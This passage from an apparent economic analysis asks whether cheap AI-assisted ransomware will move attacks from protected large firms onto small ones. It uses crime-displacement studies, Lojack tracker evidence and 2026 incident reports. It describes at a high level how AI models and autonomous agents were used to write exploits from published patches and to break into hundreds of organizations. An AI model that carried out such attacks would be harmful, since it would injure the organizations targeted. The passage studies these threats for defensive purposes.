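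Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of skilled labor. Before AI, attackers needed trained people at nearly every step, from choosing a target to moving through its network, and vulnerable firms far outnumbered those people. Fear of arrest kept some skilled people out of crime, and well-paid software jobs drew many others away, though less so in countries without much of a technology industry.

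A shortage of attackers is only part of the explanation, because a firm can be easy to break into and still not be worth attacking. In the worked example, an attempt on a small firm costs $4,000 and succeeds 20% of the time, so it is profitable only if a successful attack brings in more than $20,000. Firms that would pay less were safe no matter how many skilled attackers there were. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $400, the threshold drops to $2,000.

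### The cost of building an exploit

Besides the cost of each attempt, attackers face the fixed cost of building an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied how this cost shaped attacks before AI could do much of the work. They assume that criminals who attack in bulk will not build a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough money. Their model predicts that these criminals exploit only one flaw per version of a program, prefer simple flaws and are slow to take up new ones. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec supported these predictions. They also cite earlier research in which mass attackers on the web used only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws.

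In the model, the number of machines that an exploit can still reach after time *t* is

**N × θ × e^(−λt)**

Here *N* is the number of machines, *θ* is the share with the flaw and *λ* is the rate at which owners protect them. As an invented example, suppose an exploit reaches 100,000 machines at first and owners fix 90% of them within six months. A new exploit would reach all 100,000, and each machine that the old one can no longer reach is worth $1 to the attacker. If the new exploit costs $80,000, it pays for itself only after owners have fixed 80,000 machines, which takes about four months. If AI cuts the cost to $8,000, it pays for itself after about a week.

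High fixed costs also protected firms with unusual software. Suppose only five clinics use a certain program. An attacker who spends $80,000 on an exploit for it must make $16,000 per clinic to break even, which is more than the $12,000 that an average attempt on a small firm yields in the worked example. If the exploit costs $8,000, the attacker needs only $1,600 per clinic.

### What AI changes

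Murphy and Stone expect AI to loosen all the old limits on attackers. Criminals can hand much of an attack to an AI system, so one person can run many at once. People with little training can attack because AI can coach them or do the work. Police also lose clues. They often identify attackers by reused code, working hours and file names, but AI can write new code at any hour.

AI also gives firms less time to install a fix, because it can help attackers turn the published fix into an exploit. One security researcher got GPT-4 to do this by analyzing the changes in the code. One of the two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model now far out of date.

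Murphy and Stone consider the objection that AI helps defenders too. It can check new code, write fixes, spot suspicious traffic and keep an inventory of machines, which might have revealed the application that Equifax forgot. They reply that a lack of fixes is rarely the problem. Google's Project Zero, which hunts for software flaws, says that software makers fix 97% of the flaws it reports before its deadline for publishing them. But trailing-edge organizations are slow to install the fixes, and network monitoring tools need costly adjustment to each company's systems. Murphy and Stone still expect these organizations to benefit when leading companies repair software that everyone uses.

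Another objection is that attackers have held back on purpose, to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone answer that restraint is harder to coordinate when there are more attackers, and that attackers cannot reliably predict how much damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

A firm that plans to spend money on security only after it is attacked may not be able to get help. Murphy and Stone warn that a sudden wave of attacks would leave too few security workers to go around. Something similar happened in fall 2026, when some security companies had no capacity left and turned away victims who asked for help, according to Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026).

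### The worked example with cheaper attacks

Suppose AI raises attacker capacity in the worked example from 100 to 1,000 attempts a month and cuts the cost of an attempt on a small firm from $4,000 to $400. An attempt on a large firm still costs $10,000, and each of the 100 large firms within reach gets at most one attempt a month. An attempt on a small firm now earns

**0.20 × $60,000 − $400 = $11,600**

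Without hardening, attackers still prefer large firms, where an attempt earns $30,000. They make 100 of their 1,000 attempts there and the other 900 on small firms. With hardening, they make all 1,000 on small firms.

| | Large victims per month | Small victims per month | Total ransoms per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI attacks, no hardening | 10 | 0 | $4.0 million |
| Before AI attacks, hardening | 0 | 20 | $1.2 million |
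| AI attacks, no hardening | 10 | 180 | $14.8 million |
| AI attacks, hardening | 0 | 200 | $12.0 million |

Hardening adds 20 small victims both before and after AI, because it frees the same 100 attempts. Those 20 are the whole increase before AI, but only a tenth of the increase of 200 with AI. The other 180 would have been attacked even without hardening. Hardening still cuts total ransoms by $2.8 million a month.

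Cheaper attacks also weaken the case for diffusion. Attackers who could earn $10,000 elsewhere in the time an attempt takes gave up when attacking a small firm earned them only $8,000, but they come back when it earns them $11,600. Their incentive is even stronger if the extra capacity comes from the same people working ten times as fast, because they can then earn $116,000 in the time one attempt used to take.

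Small firms would need much better security to drive attackers away. Before AI, attacks on small firms were unprofitable if fewer than 6.7% succeeded. At $400 per attempt, they are unprofitable only if fewer than 0.7% succeed.

### What happened in fall 2026

In September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that British officials still had not seen a matching rise when the NCSC launched its annual report on November 3. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements are not fully consistent, perhaps because officials prepared the annual report before the fall incidents came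 to light.

The NCSC describes attacks much like those Murphy and Stone forecast. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers are using software, originally built for authorized security tests, that steers an AI model through an attack. They run it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other models. The agency found that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but it found no new kinds of weakness and said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

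These tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. That helps a bank with a monitoring team more than a dental practice where nobody watches the network.

Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI model to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the system had found and exploited a flaw. The security company CrowdStrike gave this account and says it tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers now often build new malware for each victim, which makes them harder to identify, as Murphy and Stone expected.

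The Argentine case is also relevant to the price of access. An affiliate who pays a broker thousands of dollars for a login cannot cut the cost of an attempt to $400 by automating everything else. For attacks to become that cheap, brokers must lower their prices or attackers must use AI to gain access themselves. Brokers who use AI can offer more logins, which should lower prices, but a growing number of buyers would raise them.

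One attacker used hundreds of AI agents against servers running PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The agents broke into at least 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 395 in all, across 48 countries, according to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026). With that many victims, even an expensive exploit costs little per organization.

GuidePoint, the security company whose report Hinton summarizes, counted a record 2,760 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, 75% more than a year earlier. The number of active groups rose from 76 to 112. Victims per group rose only from about 21 to 25, so most of the increase came from additional groups. That fits the prediction that AI lets more people attack, although some of the new names may belong to old groups. GuidePoint concludes that insurers and others should revisit risk models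 that assume attacks are limited by the effort they take, and it expects more losses at organizations once too small to justify a person's time. This is a vendor's forecast, and the leak-site counts do not show how many attacks used AI.

The sharpest rise on record comes from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a government commission. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 830 for the first 16 days of October, so the daily rate rose from about 10 to 52. Of those 830 leaks, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people, but this doesn't show how large the companies were. Large companies also reported possible leaks, including the airline ANA, the insurer Sony Life and the owner of the Muji stores.

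The number of reports can exaggerate the number of attacks, because one break-in at a shared service provider can expose many companies. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one provider that affected about 2,200 companies. Investigators also have not established how many of the October cases involved AI, though Nippon.com reports that many are thought to have.

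In a Reuters survey described by Kobie, 16 security companies elsewhere also reported a rise in breaches, of between 30% and 100%. These companies sell protection and see mainly clients who can afford it, so their impressions are weak evidence about small firms.

Connolly's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (2026) reports record ransomware activity but is more skeptical about AI. It notes that Iran and Russia attacked data centers with physical weapons in 2026, and suggests that cyberattacks using AI may not work very well in practice. But a government that wants to destroy a building has different needs from a criminal who wants to extort a clinic, and the NCSC's later report describes real attacks that caused outages and gave intruders control of systems.

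### What could still limit attackers

Besides breaking in, criminals have to find victims who will pay, negotiate with them and launder the money. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims sent only about $250,000 to its Bitcoin address, according to Murphy and Stone. Its makers' motive is unclear, so they may not have been trying hard to make money.

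Cl0p's recent campaign is a better test, because the group makes its money from extortion. It exploited a flaw in software that manufacturers use to manage product designs and named about 71 victims by late September 2026, yet Hinton reports that GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. Most of the stolen files were engineering documents, which create less legal pressure to pay than customer records do.

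Victims in general may also have become less willing to pay, since the share of GuidePoint's clients who paid fell from half to about a fifth in a year. If the average return from a break-in at a small firm fell in the same proportion, from $60,000 to about $25,000, an attempt would earn about $4,600. That is still a profit, but too little to attract someone who could earn $10,000 elsewhere in the same time.

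Some criminals seem to have run short of time after breaking in. TechRadar's *Hackers are using AI to launch so many attacks* describes attackers who were too busy to collect ransoms. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) also says the October wave overloaded ransomware gangs.

A shortage of negotiators would make displacement more important again. Suppose attackers can make 1,000 attempts a month but negotiate with only 50 victims. Without hardening, they deal with the 10 large victims first and have time for 40 small ones. With hardening, all 50 are small. Hardening accounts for 10 of those 50, or a fifth, compared with a tenth when only the number of attempts limits the attackers.

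A shortage of negotiators among attackers may do little to help small firms, because their files stay encrypted even if no one answers their messages. The shortage may also be temporary, since most negotiation happens by written chat, which AI could take over. Laundering money and persuading reluctant victims to pay look harder to automate.

Cheap attacks could also decline as organizations fix the flaws that make them possible. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but clears the brush. Murphy and Stone expect the repairs to take trailing-edge organizations months or years.

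### What each view predicts

The three views differ in what they predict for large firms, small firms, criminal income and timing:

| | Displacement view | Diffusion view | Expansion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on large firms | Fall where firms harden | Fall where firms harden | Rise, except where hardening makes them unprofitable |
| Attacks on small firms | Rise as attackers leave large firms | Stay level or fall | Rise whether or not large firms harden |
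| Total ransom income | Falls, because small victims pay less | Falls further, because some attackers quit | Rises, unless few of the new victims pay |
| Timing | Attacks on small firms rise after large firms adopt AI defenses | Attacks on small firms fall after large firms adopt AI defenses, perhaps with a delay | Attacks on small firms rise when cheap attack tools spread |

A rise in attacks on small firms fits both the displacement view and the expansion view, so attacks on large firms and total ransom income are better for testing between them. The leaks at large Japanese companies fit the expansion view better, although those companies may not have had strong AI defenses.

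The cause of the rise in attacks is hard to infer from timing because AI reached attackers and defenders within months of each other. Software makers were already issuing record numbers of fixes when the rise began in September 2026. The same advances in AI may have caused both changes, so their order doesn't establish that better defenses pushed attackers toward weaker victims. A clearer test would be an industry or country where cheap attack tools had spread but large firms had not yet strengthened their defenses. If attacks on small firms rose there too, stronger defenses could not be the cause, unless the attackers had come from places where large firms already had them.

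## How often crime moved when other targets were protected

Criminologists have studied for decades whether burglary, robbery and theft move elsewhere when police or owners protect a target. None of their studies involves AI defenses, but they contain most of the measurements of displacement.

### How researchers measure displacement

A typical study counts crimes before and after a measure starts in three areas: the treated area, a neighboring area where crime might go, and a control area that is similar but that the measure should not affect. The change in the control area is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Researchers often combine the three in a weighted displacement quotient, for which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives this formula:

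**(Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)**

Here *R* is the number of crimes in the treated area, *D* the number in the neighboring area and *C* the number in the control area. The letters *a* and *b* stand for after and before.

Suppose guards start patrolling a district and crimes there fall from 100 to 60 a year. Next door they rise from 200 to 210, and in the control area they stay at 1,000. The quotient is

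**(0.21 − 0.20) ÷ (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.25**

The treated district has 40 fewer crimes and its neighbor has 10 more, so a quarter of the prevented crime moved next door and the net reduction is 30. The quotient is therefore −0.25. At −1, all the prevented crime would have moved, and below −1, the guards would have increased crime overall. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime fell in the neighboring district too.

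A change in crime in the control area can reverse the result. If crime there had risen from 1,000 to 1,100, the expected counts would have been 220 crimes in the neighboring district and 110 in the treated one. The same counts of 210 and 60 would then give a quotient of +0.2, which indicates diffusion even though crime in the neighboring district rose.

The quotient is a proportion, so it does not give the number of crimes prevented. To find that number, Guerette adjusts each earlier count for the change in the control area and subtracts the later count. In one example, crimes fall from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the area next to it, but rise from 308 to 318 in the control area. The project prevented about 104 crimes where it operated and 27 nearby, or 131 in all.

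Both methods miss crime that moves out of the areas under study. If another 30 crimes in the first example had moved to a distant city, all 40 prevented crimes would have gone elsewhere, but the quotient would still be −0.25.

### What the reviews found

How often reviews find displacement depends heavily on whether any displacement counts or only substantial displacement. Eck's 1993 review found substantial displacement in only 9% of 33 studies. Hesseling's 1994 review found no displacement in 40% of cases, so the other 60% showed at least some sign of it.

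Guerette and Bowers published a much wider review in 2009, cited in *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019). It covered 102 evaluations of situational prevention, meaning measures that make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding to commit. These evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved (displacement) or benefits had spread (diffusion). Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%, so about half showed neither.

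The 26% is how often researchers saw displacement, not how much crime moved. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to estimate the net effect. In those, displacement to other places tended to be smaller than the reduction at the protected place, so the projects still prevented crime overall.

Studies of policing gave similar results. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 16 evaluations of police work concentrated on small areas. Crime fell significantly in those areas. It did not change significantly in neighboring areas, though the trend was toward less crime.

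Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reviewed measures covering medium-sized and large areas to check whether crime moves farther than the next few streets. They found 43 studies, none of them a randomized experiment, and could pool 20. Crime again fell where the measures applied, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

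The CREST review found displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%). This seems to conflict with the results above because CREST counted a study if it showed any form of displacement, while Guerette and Bowers counted each observation separately. If researchers checked for displacement six times in one study and found it once, CREST would count the whole study as showing displacement, while Guerette and Bowers would count one observation out of six.

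CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement because 30 of the 33 studies that looked for diffusion found it. That comparison is weak because fewer than half as many studies looked for diffusion as for displacement, and researchers may have been more likely to check for diffusion when they already saw crime falling nearby.

CREST also describes cases in which other offenses or offenders took over:

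- After a property-marking scheme, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose.
- After households installed burglary security devices, vehicle theft, bicycle theft, robbery and theft from people all rose.
- After Rotterdam's port tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, some by selling information or access cards.

These cases resemble the shifts that matter for AI hardening more than crime moving to the next street does, but there are very few of them. CREST found a change of target in only one study, of the property-marking scheme.

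### The Bogotá experiment

Blattman and colleagues doubt that the policing reviews are as reliable as they look. They examined one that pooled 13 estimates of what happened near treated places. Eight of the estimates were results that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries. Yet the studies were small, with a median of fewer than 30 treated places, and even a far larger experiment was less precise. They conclude that the true average effect on neighboring areas could be a large benefit or a large harm.

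They had run that larger experiment themselves in 2016, when they and the city of Bogotá, Colombia, picked 1,919 street segments with moderate to high crime. Each segment ran from one intersection to the next. The city chose 756 of them at random for extra patrols and raised police time there from 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. It also assigned 201 segments to better lighting and cleaning, including 75 that received extra patrols.

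The two programs prevented an estimated 101 crimes on the treated streets and added 914 on streets within 250 meters. The extra patrols added only about one crime for every 59 nearby streets, but there were more than 50,000 of those. The estimated net effect was therefore an increase:

| Type of crime | Estimated change citywide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 (2%) | −914 to +1,926 |
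| Property crime | +990 (4%) | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 (1%) | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault only | −60 (5%) | −176 to +56 |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment does not show that crime rose. It is stronger evidence that the programs did not have a large benefit. In the published version, Blattman and colleagues (2021) conclude that the two programs cannot have cut total crime by more than 2%.

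The evidence for a difference between property and violent crime is somewhat firmer, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who wants money will still want it on the next street, while a drunken fight that police prevent may not happen anywhere else. By this reasoning, ransomware should move to other targets as theft does, because the attackers want money.

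However, the difference may not hold up. Zhong (2024), in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, argues that the original test could mix up the effects of patrols on treated streets and on nearby ones. Zhong reanalyzed the data with a test designed to separate the two and found the opposite pattern. Violent crime moved to streets within 125 meters, though this result was only marginally significant, and property crime did not move.

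Zhong's explanation is that some violence, such as contract killing, is planned and can happen anywhere, while thieves depend on the opportunities on a particular street. The two papers differ on which crimes moved in Bogotá, but both predict that crime will move when offenders have a lasting motive and can get the same reward elsewhere. Ransomware meets both conditions better than most street crime does.

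Later work in Latin America has found less displacement. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), a statistical methods paper, reanalyzes a policing experiment in Medellín, Colombia. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) studies 3,423 surprise police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil. *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies* (Cabrera, Cid and Veneri, 2026) follows a patrol program in Montevideo, Uruguay, for three years.

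| City | Crime at the targeted places | Area checked for displacement | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medellín | No significant change | Up to 1 km away | Large displacement unlikely |
| Fortaleza | Violent crime down 35% | Up to 1.5 km away | None found |
| Montevideo | Robberies down 23% | Adjacent squares, 200 meters wide | No detectable rise |

The Medellín result is weak evidence about displacement, because there is no crime to displace when patrols don't prevent any. Fortaleza and Montevideo are better tests. In Fortaleza, crime rose by 6% just after a roadblock ended, but a drop below normal two to three days later offset the rise. Carvalho and Guerra think it mattered that drivers could not predict where the next roadblock would be. None of these studies covered areas more than 1.5 kilometers away.

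### When businesses protect themselves

Italian banks that hired security guards are a closer parallel to companies buying AI defenses than police patrols are, because the banks also bought protection for their own benefit. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2021) used ten years of records on robberies and on when branches hired or dismissed guards. A guard lowered a branch's chance of a robbery by 35 to 40%. For every 100 robberies that guards prevented at their own branches, more than 50 happened at nearby branches without guards instead, so the total fell by fewer than 50.

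Maheshri and Mastrobuoni found no detectable rise in robberies at nearby branches that had their own guards. They detected the displacement only when they compared branches within about a kilometer of each other, either because robbers stay close by or because the extra robberies were spread too thinly to detect over larger areas.

Banks tend to hire guards where they expect robberies, which can make guards look useless or even harmful. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni dealt with this by comparing branches in the same small area, which presumably face similar risks. Because this was not a randomized experiment, they could not rule out every other difference between the branches.

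The robbers in this study moved from one bank to another, a target of the same kind. There is less evidence that offenders move to targets of a different kind. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* reports no sign that tighter security at Australian banks led to more robberies at shops and gas stations. New identification procedures also greatly reduced check fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no shift to the other crimes they thought offenders might plausibly turn to.

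Organized crime can be more persistent. Blattman and colleagues cite research by Dell, who found that drug trafficking in Mexico moved to nearby municipalities when authorities stepped up enforcement. Traffickers, like ransomware groups, run businesses with customers, staff and income to protect.

### What carries over to ransomware

The most obvious problem with applying these studies to ransomware is that distance limits street offenders much more than online attackers. After a police crackdown in a London park, for example, street prostitutes said they stopped working because the next suitable area was too far away. Studies that find no displacement within a kilometer or two are therefore weak evidence that ransomware attackers wouldn't switch to other victims.

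Many street crimes are also impulsive. In interviews Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target when something stopped them. Some took the setback as bad luck and gave up for the day. A ransomware affiliate who has paid thousands of dollars for access to several networks is unlikely to give up after one failure.

The studies also provide little evidence about changes of target. Only 14% of the checks for displacement in the Guerette and Bowers review concerned a move to a different kind of target, and only 5% of the studies looked for a change of time. The rarity of shifts from large victims to small ones in the reviews is weak evidence if few researchers looked for them. Follow-up periods were also often short, and a ransomware group might need months to reorganize around smaller victims.

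Finding a control group is a harder problem, because displaced ransomware attacks may hit the firms that researchers use for comparison. In the example with a quotient of −0.25, suppose the other 30 crimes had moved to the control area and raised its count from 1,000 to 1,030. The quotient would be only −0.09, even though all the prevented crime had moved.

After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires, police began guarding blocks with Jewish institutions around the clock, and car theft on those blocks fell sharply compared with other blocks. Donohue and colleagues (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, point out that thieves may have moved to the comparison blocks, which would make the guards look more effective than they were. When they separated nearby blocks from distant ones, they found some signs of displacement but had too little data to be sure.

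Displaced ransomware attacks could also be too thinly spread to notice, as the Bogotá results suggest. If hardening pushed 1,000 attacks a year onto a million small firms, there would be 1,000 more victims among them, but each firm's yearly risk would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. In the British government's survey, the share of businesses reporting ransomware fell by two percentage points in one year, so a 0.1-point rise would not stand out.

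Because of these differences, the percentages in the reviews can't be used as estimates for ransomware. The diffusion found near police patrols doesn't apply well to ransomware either, since much of it probably comes from fear of arrest.

The reviews found that offenders in many settings gave up when the alternatives took more effort or paid less, which is evidence against the idea that the total amount of crime stays fixed and only moves. Some ransomware criminals might also give up, but how many is uncertain.

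The Italian bank study probably applies best to cyberattacks, because it involves private protection and planned crime for money. It suggests that total crime can fall even when displacement is large, and that the first firms to suffer may not be the smallest. If ransomware groups behave like the bank robbers, an AI-defended manufacturer would mainly push attacks onto manufacturers of similar size without such defenses. Dental practices would face greater risk only once those manufacturers became scarce.

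## Whether attackers can see who is protected

Robbers in the Italian bank study could see which branches had guards, and many switched to branches without one. Criminals who can't see who is protected have no obvious safer target. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Lojack, the car tracker that Ayres and Levitt studied. Thieves in the United States could not tell which cars had it, while in Mexico Ford advertised which models did.

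### Hidden trackers in the United States

A Lojack transmitter is about the size of a deck of cards. Installers hide it in one of many possible places in the car, and no sticker shows that the car has one. It sends no signal until the owner reports a theft, when police switch it on remotely and track it. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of Ayres and Levitt's study, reports that 95% of stolen cars with Lojack were recovered, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. The arrest rate was also three times higher for stolen cars with Lojack.

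Lojack reached Massachusetts in 1986 and served 12 American markets by the end of 1994. After its introduction, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Crime was changing quickly in those years, so Lojack probably did not cause all of these drops. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in central cities it prevented one theft a year for every three devices installed. Theft also fell somewhat in the rest of each state, and other crimes did not change much, so there was little sign of displacement.

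A car with Lojack was as likely to be stolen as any other. Its owner gained only a better chance of getting it back, so buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. According to *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, the benefit to society of one more device in high-crime areas was as much as 15 times its cost.

### Publicized trackers in Mexico

Mexican installers hid the device just as carefully, but thieves did not need to find it because Ford dealers advertised which models had it. Ford had an exclusive agreement with the Mexican distributor and put Lojack into every new car of those models, free of charge, in four states that include Mexico City and Guadalajara. The program began in 2001 with the Windstar minivan and grew to nine models.

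Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that theft risk for the Lojack cars fell by 48%, which prevented about 119 thefts a year. In states without the program, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, so about 18% of the prevented thefts moved to those states. Within 320 kilometers, the risk for those models rose by 156%. Farther away, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance.

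The data come from an association of insurers that covers more than 80% of the Mexican car insurance market. When a customer reports a theft, a copy of the insurer's report goes automatically into a shared database, with the car's model, its year and the state. The report stays there even if police recover the car, so the 48% drop reflects fewer thefts rather than more recoveries. The data don't include uninsured cars, but Gonzalez-Navarro found no sign that Lojack changed how many owners bought insurance.

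An ordinary comparison of covered and uncovered states would have missed the displacement and overstated Lojack's benefit. It relies on the assumption that, without Lojack, thefts of these models would have risen 52% in the covered states, as they did in the uncovered states, from 247 a year to about 375. They actually fell to about 128, so Lojack would have appeared to prevent about 247 thefts a year, twice the real estimate.

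Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for existing trends in each state. This method fails if something else changed theft at the same time. But a second analysis, which used only states more than 930 kilometers away for comparison, gave similar results.

Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models in the same state, even to similar ones such as other minivans and SUVs. This is probably because many thieves steal cars for their parts, and a Nissan's parts don't fit a Ford. However, the estimate is very imprecise, at 298 fewer thefts of other models a year in the covered states, give or take about 460. Thieves could therefore have replaced all 119 prevented thefts with thefts of other models without a detectable change.

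The 18% figure is also less certain than it looks. An earlier version of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro 2008), covered 13 car models and concluded that thefts in neighboring states replaced most of those that Lojack prevented.

The United States and Mexico differ in policing and in the market for stolen cars, so visibility may not explain the whole difference between the two results. The Mexican results suggest that thieves are deterred when they cannot tell whether a car's tracker works. Ford paid for only the first year of tracking, and 40% of owners then let the service lapse, but nobody could see this from outside the car. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second. Either thieves did not know about the lapses, or a 60% chance of a working tracker deterred them nearly as much as a guaranteed one.

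### How few hidden devices are enough

Hidden protection on a few cars can protect all of them if a thief has much more to lose than to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief gains $2,000 from a car without a tracker and loses $20,000, mostly through time in jail, by taking one that has it. If a share *p* of cars has a tracker and the thief cannot tell which, the average theft earns

**(1 − p) × $2,000 − p × $20,000**

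This reaches zero when *p* is 2,000 ÷ 22,000, or 1 in 11. Once 1 car in 11 has a tracker, stealing a car at random no longer makes money on average. If thieves can see which cars have trackers, they take one of the other ten and still earn $2,000.

The figure of 1 in 11 holds if stealing a car costs the thief nothing and a tracker always leads to an arrest. If each theft costs the thief $500 in time and equipment, only 1 car in 15 needs a tracker. If theft costs nothing but only a third of trackers lead to an arrest, 3 cars in 11 need one.

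Actual coverage in American cities was lower still. Only about 2% of cars had Lojack five years after it arrived, according to lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame. The risk to a thief who steals one car was therefore small, but the risk to "chop shops", which buy stolen cars and break them up for parts, was not. If 3% of cars have trackers, a shop that takes in 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one:

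**1 − 0.97^50 = 0.78**

A Lojack signal from one stolen car can lead police to an entire chop shop. Ayres and Levitt report that Lojack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

### What attackers can learn about a network

Ransomware criminals can see some of a company's defenses from outside. They can scan the internet for its exposed systems, as insurers do with applicants, and often find out which software it runs and whether that software still has a known flaw. Press releases may also name the company as a member of an AI defense program. But outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone monitors the internal network or whether the backups work.

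| Defense | When an attacker learns of it | Closer parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly announced membership of an AI defense program | Before any attempt | Mexico |
| Repaired flaws in exposed systems | During a scan, at almost no cost | Mexico |
| Monitoring inside the network | After breaking in, perhaps only when cut off | United States |
| Working backups | After encrypting the files, when the victim refuses to pay | United States |

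AI tools that repair exposed systems may push attackers toward other companies, while tools that monitor a network from within are more likely to waste attackers' time.

Moore, Gandal and Kashchuk (2026), in *How do ransomware groups choose their targets?*, matched 5,190 incidents by 151 groups with data on each victim's software. Using certain business software was associated with a higher risk of ransomware, often more so if the software had many known flaws. Leaked chats showed that some groups chose victims by their revenue and observable technology. Some groups concentrated on particular software and revenue levels, while others seemed more opportunistic, with victims similar to the overall mix.

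Black Basta, a ransomware group whose internal chats leaked, preferred companies with high revenue and known weaknesses, according to Health-ISAC (2025), which shares threat warnings among healthcare organizations. Its members shared company profiles from ZoomInfo, a business database. *Black Basta Leak*, an analysis by the threat intelligence company KELA, matched at least 11% of those profiles to companies that later became confirmed victims. The true share may be higher, since victims who pay often never appear on the group's leak site. On average, a company appeared on that site about 75 days after its profile first came up in the chats.

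The security company Forescout reports that LockBit's leaked database also contains notes on victims' revenue. But the notes belong to copies of the ransomware that affiliates generated for particular victims, so affiliates may have used them to set the ransom rather than to choose whom to attack.

This screening covers money and exposed software, so attackers learn little from it about internal monitoring or backups. Many attackers may not screen that much. The NCSC and NCA think most attackers take whatever access they can get, and research by the security company Sophos, summarized in it-daily's *Opportunity makes a thief*, supports this view.

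Sophos also notes that few banks become ransomware victims, although banks are rich and have strong reasons to pay. It credits regulation, which makes all banks invest in security, so that none loses business to a cheaper competitor that doesn't. Victim counts can't show whether attackers avoid banks or try them and fail. The difference matters because attackers who try and fail have less time left for other victims.

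Attackers can also guess who is protected from a company's size if most large companies have AI monitoring and few small ones do, much as car thieves in Mexico could guess from a Ford's model whether it had a hidden tracker. Hidden monitoring would then deter attacks on small firms only if enough of them had it too.

The software a company uses may also influence where attacks move. Thieves in Mexico who wanted Windstar parts turned to Windstars in other states. A group that specializes in one brand of firewall might likewise turn to other companies with that firewall, whatever their size. But ransomware groups have less reason than parts thieves to stick to one kind of target, because they want money rather than parts for a particular model.

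### When getting caught costs only time

American car thieves risked jail, but an intruder who trips a hidden alarm is rarely arrested and can try another company the same day. The intruder loses only the time and money spent on the attempt, and AI makes attempts cheaper.

In the earlier worked example, an attempt on a small firm costs $4,000 and brings in $12,000 on average before costs. Suppose a share *p* of small firms has hidden monitoring that always stops the attack. Attackers then break even when

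**(1 − p) × $12,000 = $4,000**

so two-thirds of small firms need the monitoring before attacks stop paying. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $400, about 97% of them need it. A penalty for getting caught makes a large difference:

| Crime | Cost per attempt | Extra loss when caught | Share with hidden protection at which crime stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car theft | $0 | $20,000 | 9% |
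| Attack on a small firm before AI | $4,000 | $0 | 67% |
| Attack on a small firm with AI | $400 | $0 | 97% |
| The same, with a penalty | $400 | $20,000 | 36% |

### Decoys and tracing

Defenders can make failed attacks take more effort by planting decoys, which are fake servers, files or passwords that employees have no reason to touch. Anyone who uses one is probably an intruder. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an experiment in which more than 130 professional security testers attacked a test network. When the network contained decoys, every tester set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine, and 52% of their commands went to decoys. The decoys had the most effect on testers whom the researchers had warned about possible deception.

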